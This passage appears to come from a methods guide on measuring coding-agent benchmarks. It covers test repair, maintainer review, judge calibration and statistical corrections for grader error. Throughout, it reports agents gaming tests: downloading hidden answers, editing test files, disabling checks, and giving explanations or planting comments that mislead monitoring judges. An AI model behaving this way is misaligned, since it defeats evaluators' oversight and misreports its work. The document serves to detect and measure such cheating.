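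*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) explains that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench more often relax the test than add the missing detail to the assignment, because telling the agent what the grader expects also reveals part of the solution. This is a good reason when the detail is hard to work out. But stating an arbitrary function name like `get_annotation` in the assignment reveals little and is safer than rewriting the test.

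Loosening a test can let wrong patches through. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the over-strict tests, then re-marked 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. But when they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed. Many of the patches they inspected in this second group fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the 61% probably includes some wrong patches.

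If all of those patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would pass 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 7–12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound. *SWE-ABS* lowered scores on the same benchmark by an average of 14.6 points, so the two kinds of error may largely cancel in the published totals, though not on individual tasks and not necessarily for every agent.

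Repairs can also favour the models whose failed runs were used to find the faults. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, but Dan and colleagues had used failed runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for unfair tasks. Repairing or removing those tasks tends to raise the scores of these two models in particular. The comparison would be fairer if auditors also examined failures by other models and checked a random sample of passes with the same care.

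## Checking model judges and human reviewers

Even a well-repaired test suite shows only whether code behaves as the tests require. An evaluator may also need to know whether the code is good enough to keep and whether the agent produced it without cheating. People and language models can judge both, but they make mistakes, so an evaluator has to measure their error rates too.

### Work that tests cannot do

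The most familiar of these jobs is judging code quality. A patch can pass every test and still be needlessly long or ignore the project's conventions. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, often send such patches back.

Model judges and human reviewers are also used to find cheating. Zheng and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task that requires agents to match related telecom records. One agent wrote a program to do this from the supplied files. Another found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks because the tests checked only the final file.

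A reviewer also has to settle disputed passes, such as those of the Django patches that a new test rejected over a numeric password. Another test cannot show whether the new requirement is reasonable, so the reviewer has to read the assignment and decide.

AISI's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. People cannot read them all, so evaluators have models read most of them and have people check the models.

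Sensitivity and specificity measure the accuracy of a judge that decides whether a patch is correct, as they do for a test suite. For a judge that looks for cheating, the similar figures are the catch rate, which is the share of cheating runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest runs it flags.

### How maintainers judged passing patches

The most informative study of human review is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. In total, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

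The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of their project as it stood before the fix, and either accepted the patch or requested changes. METR withheld the source of each patch but told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, because the projects' usual checks could not run on such old code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

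METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR uses that 68% as a baseline, dividing each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%. The automated scores stay the same because every human patch passes the tests. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after adjustment.

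The division assumes that a maintainer who rejects a merged human patch is making a mistake, and would wrongly reject good agent patches equally often. But some rejections of human patches may be correct, because a project can raise its standards over the years. The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the adjusted scores are too high.

The blinding was also imperfect. METR acknowledges that a maintainer might recognise a patch already in the project, or guess from a patch's style that a model wrote it. If maintainers were lenient towards human patches they recognised, the 68% is too high and the adjustment raises the agents' scores too little.

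The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. Even a 16-point gap is large, so the main finding is sound.

METR counts every patch that fails the tests as one the maintainers would reject. Its check of the 31 failed patches supports this, since maintainers found valid work for only one of the 27 tasks involved. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and the audits in the previous section found far more over-strict tests.

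The maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, and others because they did not fix the reported problem or broke something else. Only the second group are false passes in the ordinary sense, since a patch rejected for style may be an excellent fix that needs tidying. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. METR expects better prompting to solve many of these problems, and notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human programmers usually do.

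The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so the pytest figure may reflect that person's standards more than the project's. The two scikit-learn maintainers split their patches, so the study has no data on how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. Anyone repeating the study should have two maintainers review at least some of the patches. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for current agents may be quite different.

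### Calibrating a judge

An evaluator can check a human panel and a model judge in much the same way. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure drawn from the experience of AISI, CAISI, METR and others. Adapted to coding agents, it has six steps:

1. Write the rubric. It should define every verdict and give examples of what counts and what does not. A rubric for cheating should separate attempts from successes. In the run from the previous sections where an agent switched off part of a proof checker, the agent had also tried to edit a build cache, but it abandoned that attempt and the edit did not affect the result.
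2. Draw the cases. They should cover different models, passes and fails, and every verdict the judge can give, including borderline ones. They must also include runs that the judge did not flag, because a reviewer who reads only flagged runs can find false alarms but never a missed case.
3. Label them blind and independently. At least two people should read each case in random order, without seeing the judge's verdict, the model's name or each other's labels. One careful person is enough for a plain fact, such as whether a command failed.
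4. Adjudicate. A third person settles the disagreements, running the code where that would help. The original labels are worth keeping because they show which cases are hard. Some cases will remain unclear, and forcing a verdict on them would make the judge's error rates look more precise than they are.
5. Measure the error rates, separately for each tested model and type of case. The cases should be ones that nobody used to write the rubric.
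6. Repeat the process when the judge or its prompt changes, and when a new model is tested, because a new agent may cheat in ways that the old cases do not include.

Sampling by verdict can distort the result of the fifth step. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers read all 100 and confirm 80, then read 100 of the 900 unflagged runs and find two more cases of cheating. Counting only the cases reviewers found, the judge caught 80 of 82, or 98%. But at the rate found in the sample, all 900 unflagged runs would contain about 18 cases, so the real catch rate is closer to 80 of 98, or 82%.

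Dubois and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on agents that refuse to attempt hacking challenges. Their judge sorted 400 transcripts into four kinds of refusal and compliance with 99.0% accuracy. This is much easier than finding subtle cheating, so one researcher was enough to supply the correct labels. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some models gave up by claiming that a task was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the judge on the validation set again. The new definition is better, but measuring how much the judge improved requires new cases.

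Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets it so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs in a held-out set, which makes the rate of false alarms explicit. However, the published results come from the same cases used to choose the prompts and cut-offs, so they probably overstate the judges' accuracy slightly.

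### Agreement between reviewers

When two reviewers label the same cases, evaluators often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two people read 100 transcripts and reach these verdicts:

| | Second reviewer: cheating | Second reviewer: honest |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: cheating** | 5 | 5 |
| **First reviewer: honest** | 5 | 85 |

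They agree on 90 transcripts, which seems impressive. But each calls 90% of the transcripts honest, so they would often agree even if they assigned their verdicts at random. They would both say "honest" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "cheating" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

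Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the same two people agreed on 90 of 100 transcripts but each called half of them cheating, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky unless the mix of cases is similar.

A high kappa does not show that either reviewer is right. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents cheated, and both reviewers spot the same ten and miss the same ten. They agree on every transcript, so kappa is 1, but each has a catch rate of 50%. Two judges built on the same model could easily share mistakes like this. The 74% overlap between OpenAI's engineers and its reviewing agents on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't show that either group was right, since both could have been wrong about the same task.

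Low agreement among human reviewers is more informative than high agreement. If qualified reviewers disagree about what makes a good patch, the rubric may be vague or the question may be a matter of taste. Either way, a model judge's apparent errors depend partly on whose labels the evaluator chose.

### How CAISI searched its transcripts

CAISI used a model-based tool to find the copied solutions and exploited checks described in earlier sections. The tool gives each transcript to three reviewer models with a rubric written for that benchmark. The rubric lists known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a category for anything else. The reviewers also receive the original grader's score for the attempt and the intended solution.

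For each kind of cheating it finds, a reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to the evidence. Dubois and colleagues recommend such citations because model judges sometimes report things that are clearly not in the transcript.

CAISI averages the three scores and counts a detection if the result is at least 5. This reduces the influence of one erratic reviewer, but it can also outweigh a reviewer who is right. Scores of 9, 3 and 2 average 4.7, so they don't count as a detection even though one reviewer is almost certain. Sending such disagreements to a person would be safer than relying on the average.

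CAISI deliberately began with overzealous reviewers because it could read and discard false alarms, but behaviour that was never flagged would have stayed hidden. One simple rule flagged every internet search, and another flagged every success that differed from the expected solution. People then read the flagged runs, and CAISI refined the rubric and kept the human labels to check later versions. CAISI found the cases where reviewers disagreed especially useful for spotting unclear rules.

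The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Without these, they had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and they raised false alarms on hacking challenges, where designers hide the secret string in many different places.

Some false alarms came from bad instructions to the tested agent. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the affected program's source code legitimate. It rewrote the rule to allow source code downloads and prohibit reading about the vulnerability online. Clearer instructions of this kind reduced false alarms.

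CAISI's tool also flagged many unsuccessful attempts to cheat. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, agents edited test files that the harness restores before grading. Evaluators should include these attempts in a report on the agent's conduct but should not adjust its score for them.

### How accurate model judges are

Early results for model judges on code were discouraging. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. Even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was frequently wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 models on code generation, bug repair and test writing, and all were substantially less accurate than on earlier, easier benchmarks. The judges could not run the code, a serious handicap that an evaluator can often avoid. Newer models are probably better, but *Bias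 in the Loop* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that verdicts on code still depend on the model, the type of task and the wording of the prompt.

The most detailed test of cheating detection is TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts from the company Patronus AI, described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts. Of these, 268 contain one or more of 54 kinds of cheating, such as editing tests or raising a time limit instead of making slow code faster, and the other 249 contain none. Three software engineers independently reviewed the transcripts and rejected about a fifth of the original set. Their average kappa on whether a transcript contained cheating was 0.78.

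GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for cheating and honest transcripts and so reflect both missed cases and false alarms. Deshpande and colleagues call the score a detection rate, but it doesn't measure the share of cheating that the judge caught. A judge that called every transcript honest would score about 33% on TRACE. One that guessed at random would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2 did no better than chance by this measure when it read transcripts one at a time.

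Cheating may be easier or harder to detect in real evaluations than in TRACE. Deshpande and colleagues told Opus to make the cheating subtle and the honest transcripts hard to recognise as honest, so TRACE has few obvious cases. But the Claude monitors in *ImpossibleBench* also missed much of the cheating on its SWE-bench tasks, even though those agents were not trying to produce difficult examples. In both studies, monitors missed too much cheating for an unflagged transcript to be taken as proof of honesty.

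Comparing transcripts is practical because evaluators usually have many attempts at the same task. A strange shortcut stands out beside nine ordinary solutions. Adding honest transcripts to the group improved detection further. The method should work less well if most of the agents cheat in the same way, since cheating then looks normal.

The model judges also had more trouble recognising cheating when they had to understand the task's purpose than when the cheating was visible in the form of the code. The engineers did well on both kinds. This suggests having models search for known patterns while people concentrate on whether a strange solution does what the user wanted.

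### Judges and related models

A model judge may favour its own work or that of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Stopping judges from scoring their own answers is therefore not enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) accounts for this by measuring family preference in panels whose judges never score their own answers.

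A judge may prefer code from its own model family because that code is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of that preference was for answers that were in fact better. The preference was harmful when a judge favoured its own wrong answer. This persisted mainly on tasks that the judge itself performed badly on, and it happened less when the judge reasoned for longer before giving a verdict.

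In evaluations of frontier agents, the disputed cases are often hard ones that the judge could not have solved either, and its bias is most likely to cause grading errors in those cases. Giving the judge the gold patch and the test results should help, because it then relies less on its own solution.

The bias does not appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that frontier judges favoured models from their own families. Its weighted panel of judges agreed with human reviewers at a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a simple average. Child safety is a long way from code, so an evaluator should measure the bias on their own data instead of assuming it is present or absent.

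*Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes a direct way to test whether a judge favours its own model family. For each answer, the evaluator compares the judge's score with a trusted reference score. If a judge rates its own family's patches 10 points above the reference and everyone else's 2 points above, the 8-point difference is evidence of favouritism. If its family's patches get higher scores from both the judge and the reference, they are probably better. The check is especially useful when a developer uses its own model to judge its own products, as Anthropic does when it looks for memorised patches.

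### Agents whose words mislead the judge

A transcript contains both the agent's work and its account of that work, and the account may mislead a judge. In *ImpossibleBench*, a monitor missed cheating that an agent had described as backward compatibility. An ordinary-sounding reason like this may be enough to mislead a judge, even if the agent never addresses the judge directly.

A user's approval can also mislead a judge. In one TRACE transcript, a trusting user accepts the agent's work despite a hidden fault, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that this could lead a judge to overlook the cheating. Length may also mislead a judge, since Dubois and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of model judges. An agent could also use prompt injection against the judge by planting an instruction to it in a code comment.

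An evaluator can measure how an agent's explanations affect a judge by having the judge grade the same set of wrong patches twice, first with only the code and test results, then with the explanations added. If the judge passes 10% of the patches without the explanations and 25% with them, the explanations have raised its error rate on wrong patches by 15 percentage points. The evaluator should repeat the test with correct patches, because a good explanation can also help a judge recognise an unusual but valid solution.

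An agent's commentary can help reveal cheating, because agents sometimes write that they are searching for the hidden fix, and this may be the clearest evidence available. Instead of removing the commentary altogether, it is better to have one judge read only the commands, their outputs and the final patch, while another reads everything. A person can then examine the runs on which the judges disagree.

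### Why a flag should lead to a review

When cheating is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the judge is fairly good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 80% of the cheating runs but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 16 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If 300 of the runs involved cheating, the same judge would flag 240 cheating runs and 35 honest ones, and about 87% of its flags would be right.

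CAISI's advice fits this arithmetic. Where violations are rare, it suggests that evaluators find them through transcript analysis and discard the affected runs by hand. Where they are common across a benchmark, it suggests that evaluators might add a judge to the scoring system that automatically fails the affected runs. Humans still need to review a sample of these failures, because a judge biased against one model's working style could lower that model's score on every benchmark.

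Public leaderboards face a harder problem, since submitters run their own agents and have a reason to want high scores. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* describes three submissions to its benchmarks whose harnesses had supplied answers or tests:

- OB-1, from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored in its program. Terminal-Bench removed it, and the company apologised publicly.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests folder while setting up the agent. The company said that this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited it to resubmit.
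- ForgeCode's agent starts by writing an AGENTS.md file of instructions for itself. In several trials it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those trials to zero.

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing trial, and an agent judge reads each one. A trial scores zero if the agent exploited a loophole, but Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission if the developer cheated. This distinction is sensible because shipping the answers with an agent is worse than failing to stop it from searching the web.

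However, the judge may be unable to detect the worst cases. If a harness decrypts a stored solution and gives it to the model, the transcript might show only an agent that solved the task unusually easily. Terminal-Bench also runs automatic checks for faulty configurations and relies on its community to find cheating by submitters. Running the harness on tasks that the submitter has never seen would be a stronger check for stored answers.

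Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and Terminal-Bench plans to publish the judge so that submitters can test their entries before submitting them. Publishing it is fairer to honest developers, who can fix a loophole before they lose a score over it, but it also lets dishonest developers revise a harness until the judge no longer flags it. Evaluators could limit that risk by keeping a second judge private and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the public judge cleared.

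## Correcting a score for grader error and chance

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can use a short formula to estimate the true score from the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test. It also works for any grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

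Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. An agent that solved nothing would still score 40%, because the grader passes 40% of wrong solutions, and an agent that solved everything would score only 95%. True scores from 0 to 100% therefore map to reported scores from 40% to 95%, a range of 55 points. A reported score of 80% is 40 points up that range, so the true score is about 40 ÷ 55, or 72.7%.

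The general formula starts from the two sources of passes, correct solutions and wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 72.7% again. On 500 tasks, the agent would have solved about 364. The grader would have passed about 345 of those and about 55 of the 136 wrong attempts, for a total of 400 passes, or 80%.

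The correction can also raise a score. This grader's false passes and false fails cancel out when the true pass rate is about 89%, and it scores any better agent too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this pattern is general, with an imperfect judge overrating weak models and underrating strong ones. These errors also narrow the measured gap between agents. With the grader in the example, a true gap of ten points shrinks to 5.5.

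The formula corrects only the total. It cannot tell the evaluator which of the 400 passes are wrong.

### What the correction costs in precision

If the 500 tasks are independent, the reported 80% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 3.5 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.55, which widens the margin to 6.4 points even if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly.

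In practice the evaluator has to estimate those rates from a calibration set, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes it. Write P for the observed rate, T for the corrected rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and n for the number of tasks. If the calibration set has a correct solutions and b wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

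[P(1 − P) ÷ n + T² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ a + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ b] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00032, 0.00025 and 0.00018. Their sum is 0.00075, and its square root divided by 0.55 is about 0.050. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.8 points, so the true rate is probably between 63% and 83%.

That result is much less impressive than "80%, plus or minus 3.5", but the narrower interval, from 76.5% to 83.5%, excludes the best estimate of 72.7%.

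Running more tasks would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 7.4 points with the same calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how many correct and wrong cases to add. The calibration set generally needs more correct cases for a strong agent and more wrong cases for a weak one. In this example, an even split is already close to the best.

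### When the correction reverses a ranking

Suppose a second agent, Agent B, has a reported score of 78%, two points below that of the agent above, Agent A. The grader's sensitivity is 95% for both agents, but its specificity is 80% for Agent B and 60% for Agent A. Agent B's corrected score is (0.78 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 77.3%, which is 4.6 points higher than Agent A's.

Specificity can differ like this for ordinary reasons. One agent's mistakes may crash the program, while another's may affect only a rare case that the tests don't cover. Test quality also varies from task to task, so the grader's error rate depends on which tasks an agent gets wrong.

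An evaluator who measured specificity only on Agent A's solutions and applied the 60% to both agents would estimate Agent B's true rate at 69.1%. This correction would make the comparison worse by increasing Agent A's apparent lead from 2.0 points to 3.6. The evaluator therefore has to measure error rates on each agent's own attempts.

The reversal in this example shows that the reported two-point lead is no reason to prefer Agent A. It does not prove that Agent B is better, because with 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration cases for each agent, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points.

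Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more extreme case in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, he got these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 points | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
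| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by this number, so small errors in the measured rates had a huge effect on Gemma's corrected score. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval too wide to be useful.

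A code grader that runs tests should be far better than this judge, but comparisons between closely matched models are easily distorted even with a reasonable judge. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal, and the judge's quality was 0.40 for one and 0.52 for the other. Using the same error rates for both still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's quality for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when the values are low or far apart.

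### Prediction-powered inference

The evaluator in the example might have done better to skip the correction and have people judge 200 of the agent's attempts, chosen at random, instead of the 200 calibration cases. The share they found correct would have had a margin of error of 6.2 points, compared with 9.8 for the corrected score.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, although the strongest came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, was good enough.

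Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 500 attempts that no person has checked. On another 200 random attempts by the same agent, the judge passes 161 and people find 147 correct. The judge's pass count is 14 too high, or 7% of the 200, so the evaluator subtracts 7 points from 80% and reports 73%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how far to rely on the judge. Its estimate is

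human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled attempts − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is the 73% above. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance, about 0.49 here, which gives an estimate of 73.3%. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes very unstable.

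Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods and prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the grader in the example, with 500 unlabelled attempts, the margins are:

| Method | What people label | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions | 9.8 points |
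| Human labels alone | 200 random attempts | 6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 random attempts | 6.3 points |
| PPI++ | 200 random attempts | 5.3 points |

The basic method is no better than human labels alone here because the grader passes so many wrong solutions. PPI++ improves slightly on both, but an evaluator would gain more from a better grader.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled attempts to be a random sample of the attempts the score describes. The balanced set of 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions does not meet this requirement. The grader passes 67.5% of that set when only 50% is correct, so the evaluator would subtract 17.5 points and report 62.5%, about ten points too low. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this problem because it needs only the grader's error rates, not the share of correct solutions, to be the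 same in the labelled and scored attempts.

Choosing which attempts to label during the review also causes problems. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on these methods for AI evaluation assumes that the choice does not depend on earlier results. A reviewer who finds a suspicious patch and then labels more like it breaks that assumption. Reviewers can still plan in advance for different kinds of task. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides the data into groups and reports considerably better confidence intervals than the ungrouped method. For code, the groups could be repositories or levels of difficulty.

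### Rare behaviour and runs without a flag

As the previous section showed, most flags can be wrong when cheating is rare. The flag rate is then also a poor estimate of the cheating rate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags (about 15%) are correct, and the flag rate of 5.9% is almost six times the true cheating rate.

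The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true cheating rate of 1% only if the evaluator has the false-alarm rate exactly right. If the false-alarm rate is 5% but the evaluator uses 4%, the corrected cheating rate is 2.2%. If they use 6%, it falls slightly below zero. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within one point would take about 1,800 runs known to be honest. Having people read all 585 flagged runs would be less work and would also show which runs to discard.

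Evaluators often round a negative estimate up to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. A rounded zero means only that the detector could not distinguish the behaviour from its false alarms.

Sometimes there is nothing to correct because no run failed. If n independent runs produce no failures and the check would have caught any, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

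1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3 ÷ n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. AISI had about nine runs for each of the five models that took no unsanctioned action in July, so the true rate for each could be as high as about 28%.

The bound is higher if the detector misses cases. If it catches 90% of failures, 300 runs without a flag give an upper bound of about 1.1%, and if it catches only 20%, the bound is about 5%. Without a measured catch rate, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that reported no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch, which no formula could have recovered from the judge's verdicts alone.

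### Repeated runs and related tasks

Agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so many evaluators run each task several times and average the results. (This average is not the same as success within k attempts.) Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of chance, the choice of tasks and the variation between runs of the same task. With n tasks and K runs of each,

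variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs per task shrink only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, the chance of passing a task is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

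For 500 such tasks, the margin is 4.4 points with one run each and 3.1 points with four. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 runs as 2,000 independent tasks would calculate a margin of 2.2 points, which is smaller than the 2.5 points that would remain even after infinitely many runs of each task. Averaging each task's runs and then calculating the margin from the 500 averages avoids this mistake.

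Tasks from the same repository are not independent either. An agent that has trouble with one project's build system may fail a whole series of its tasks. If each repository supplies the same number of tasks, m, and the results within a repository have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose 500 tasks come equally from 12 repositories, and r is 0.1. The variance is about five times as large, and a margin of 3.5 points becomes 7.9. If the tasks came from 50 repositories, the margin would be only 4.8 points. For the same number of tasks, a benchmark with more repositories can give a much more precise score.

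Miller measured this effect on benchmarks outside coding. Allowing for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small. If a published standard error were 50% too small, the correct one would be twice as large.

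Whether to group tasks by repository depends on the claim. If a company wants to know how an agent will do on its own code, the benchmark's 12 repositories are a sample of the projects the agent might have faced, and grouping is essential. If the claim concerns only those 12 projects, the choice of repositories adds no uncertainty. With so few repositories, even the wider margin of error that grouping produces is only a rough guide.

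A computer can combine these sources of error by simulation, a method called the bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used it for groups of reviews about the same paper. Adapted to coding tasks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw repositories at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. Keep all the tasks and runs of each one together.
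2. Calculate the observed pass rate for this new set.
3. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, which vary as much as the size of the calibration set implies.
4. Apply the Rogan-Gladen correction.

After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Calibration cases need the same care as tasks, because 100 patches for ten tasks contain much less information than 100 patches for 100 tasks. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups.

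### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two agents is better. When both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, counting only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails.

Suppose one agent passes 400 of 500 tasks and the other passes 385, a difference of three points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of 5.1 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The task-by-task results contain more information:

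| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent passes** | 365 | 35 |
| **First agent fails** | 20 | 80 |

The agents differ on only 55 tasks, and the first wins 35 of them. The margin on the difference is now 1.96 × √(55 − 15² ÷ 500) ÷ 500, or 2.9 points, so the 3-point lead just excludes a tie. Miller notes that this gain requires no extra runs. Readers can repeat the calculation only if the evaluator publishes the result of every task, since the two totals don't show how often the agents disagreed.

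Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty, which both agents share, but not grader errors that favour one agent. If some of the first agent's 35 wins are false passes, the comparison will be wrong even though it is precise. Checking all 55 disagreements by hand is much faster than checking 1,000 attempts, but it would miss tasks on which the grader wrongly gave both agents the same mark.

Comparing every pair of agents on a leaderboard can also make equally good agents appear different by chance. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *evalci* tests every pair and raises the standard of evidence to account for the number of comparisons.

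### When the correction fails

The formula fails if the calibration cases are unlike the attempts being scored. Suppose an evaluator measures the example grader's specificity as 90% on crude mistakes, when it is really 60% on the agent's own wrong solutions. The correction then raises a score that was already too high to 82.4%, and makes the published result look more trustworthy.

Agents that learn what the grader accepts cause a similar failure. Suppose Agent A's developer trains a new version against this grader. The new version solves no more tasks, but it gets better at making wrong solutions pass, so the grader's specificity falls from 60% to 30% and the reported score rises from 80% to 88%. If the evaluator still uses the old specificity, the corrected score rises from 72.7% to 87.6%. The correction therefore increases the false gain from 8 points to about 15.

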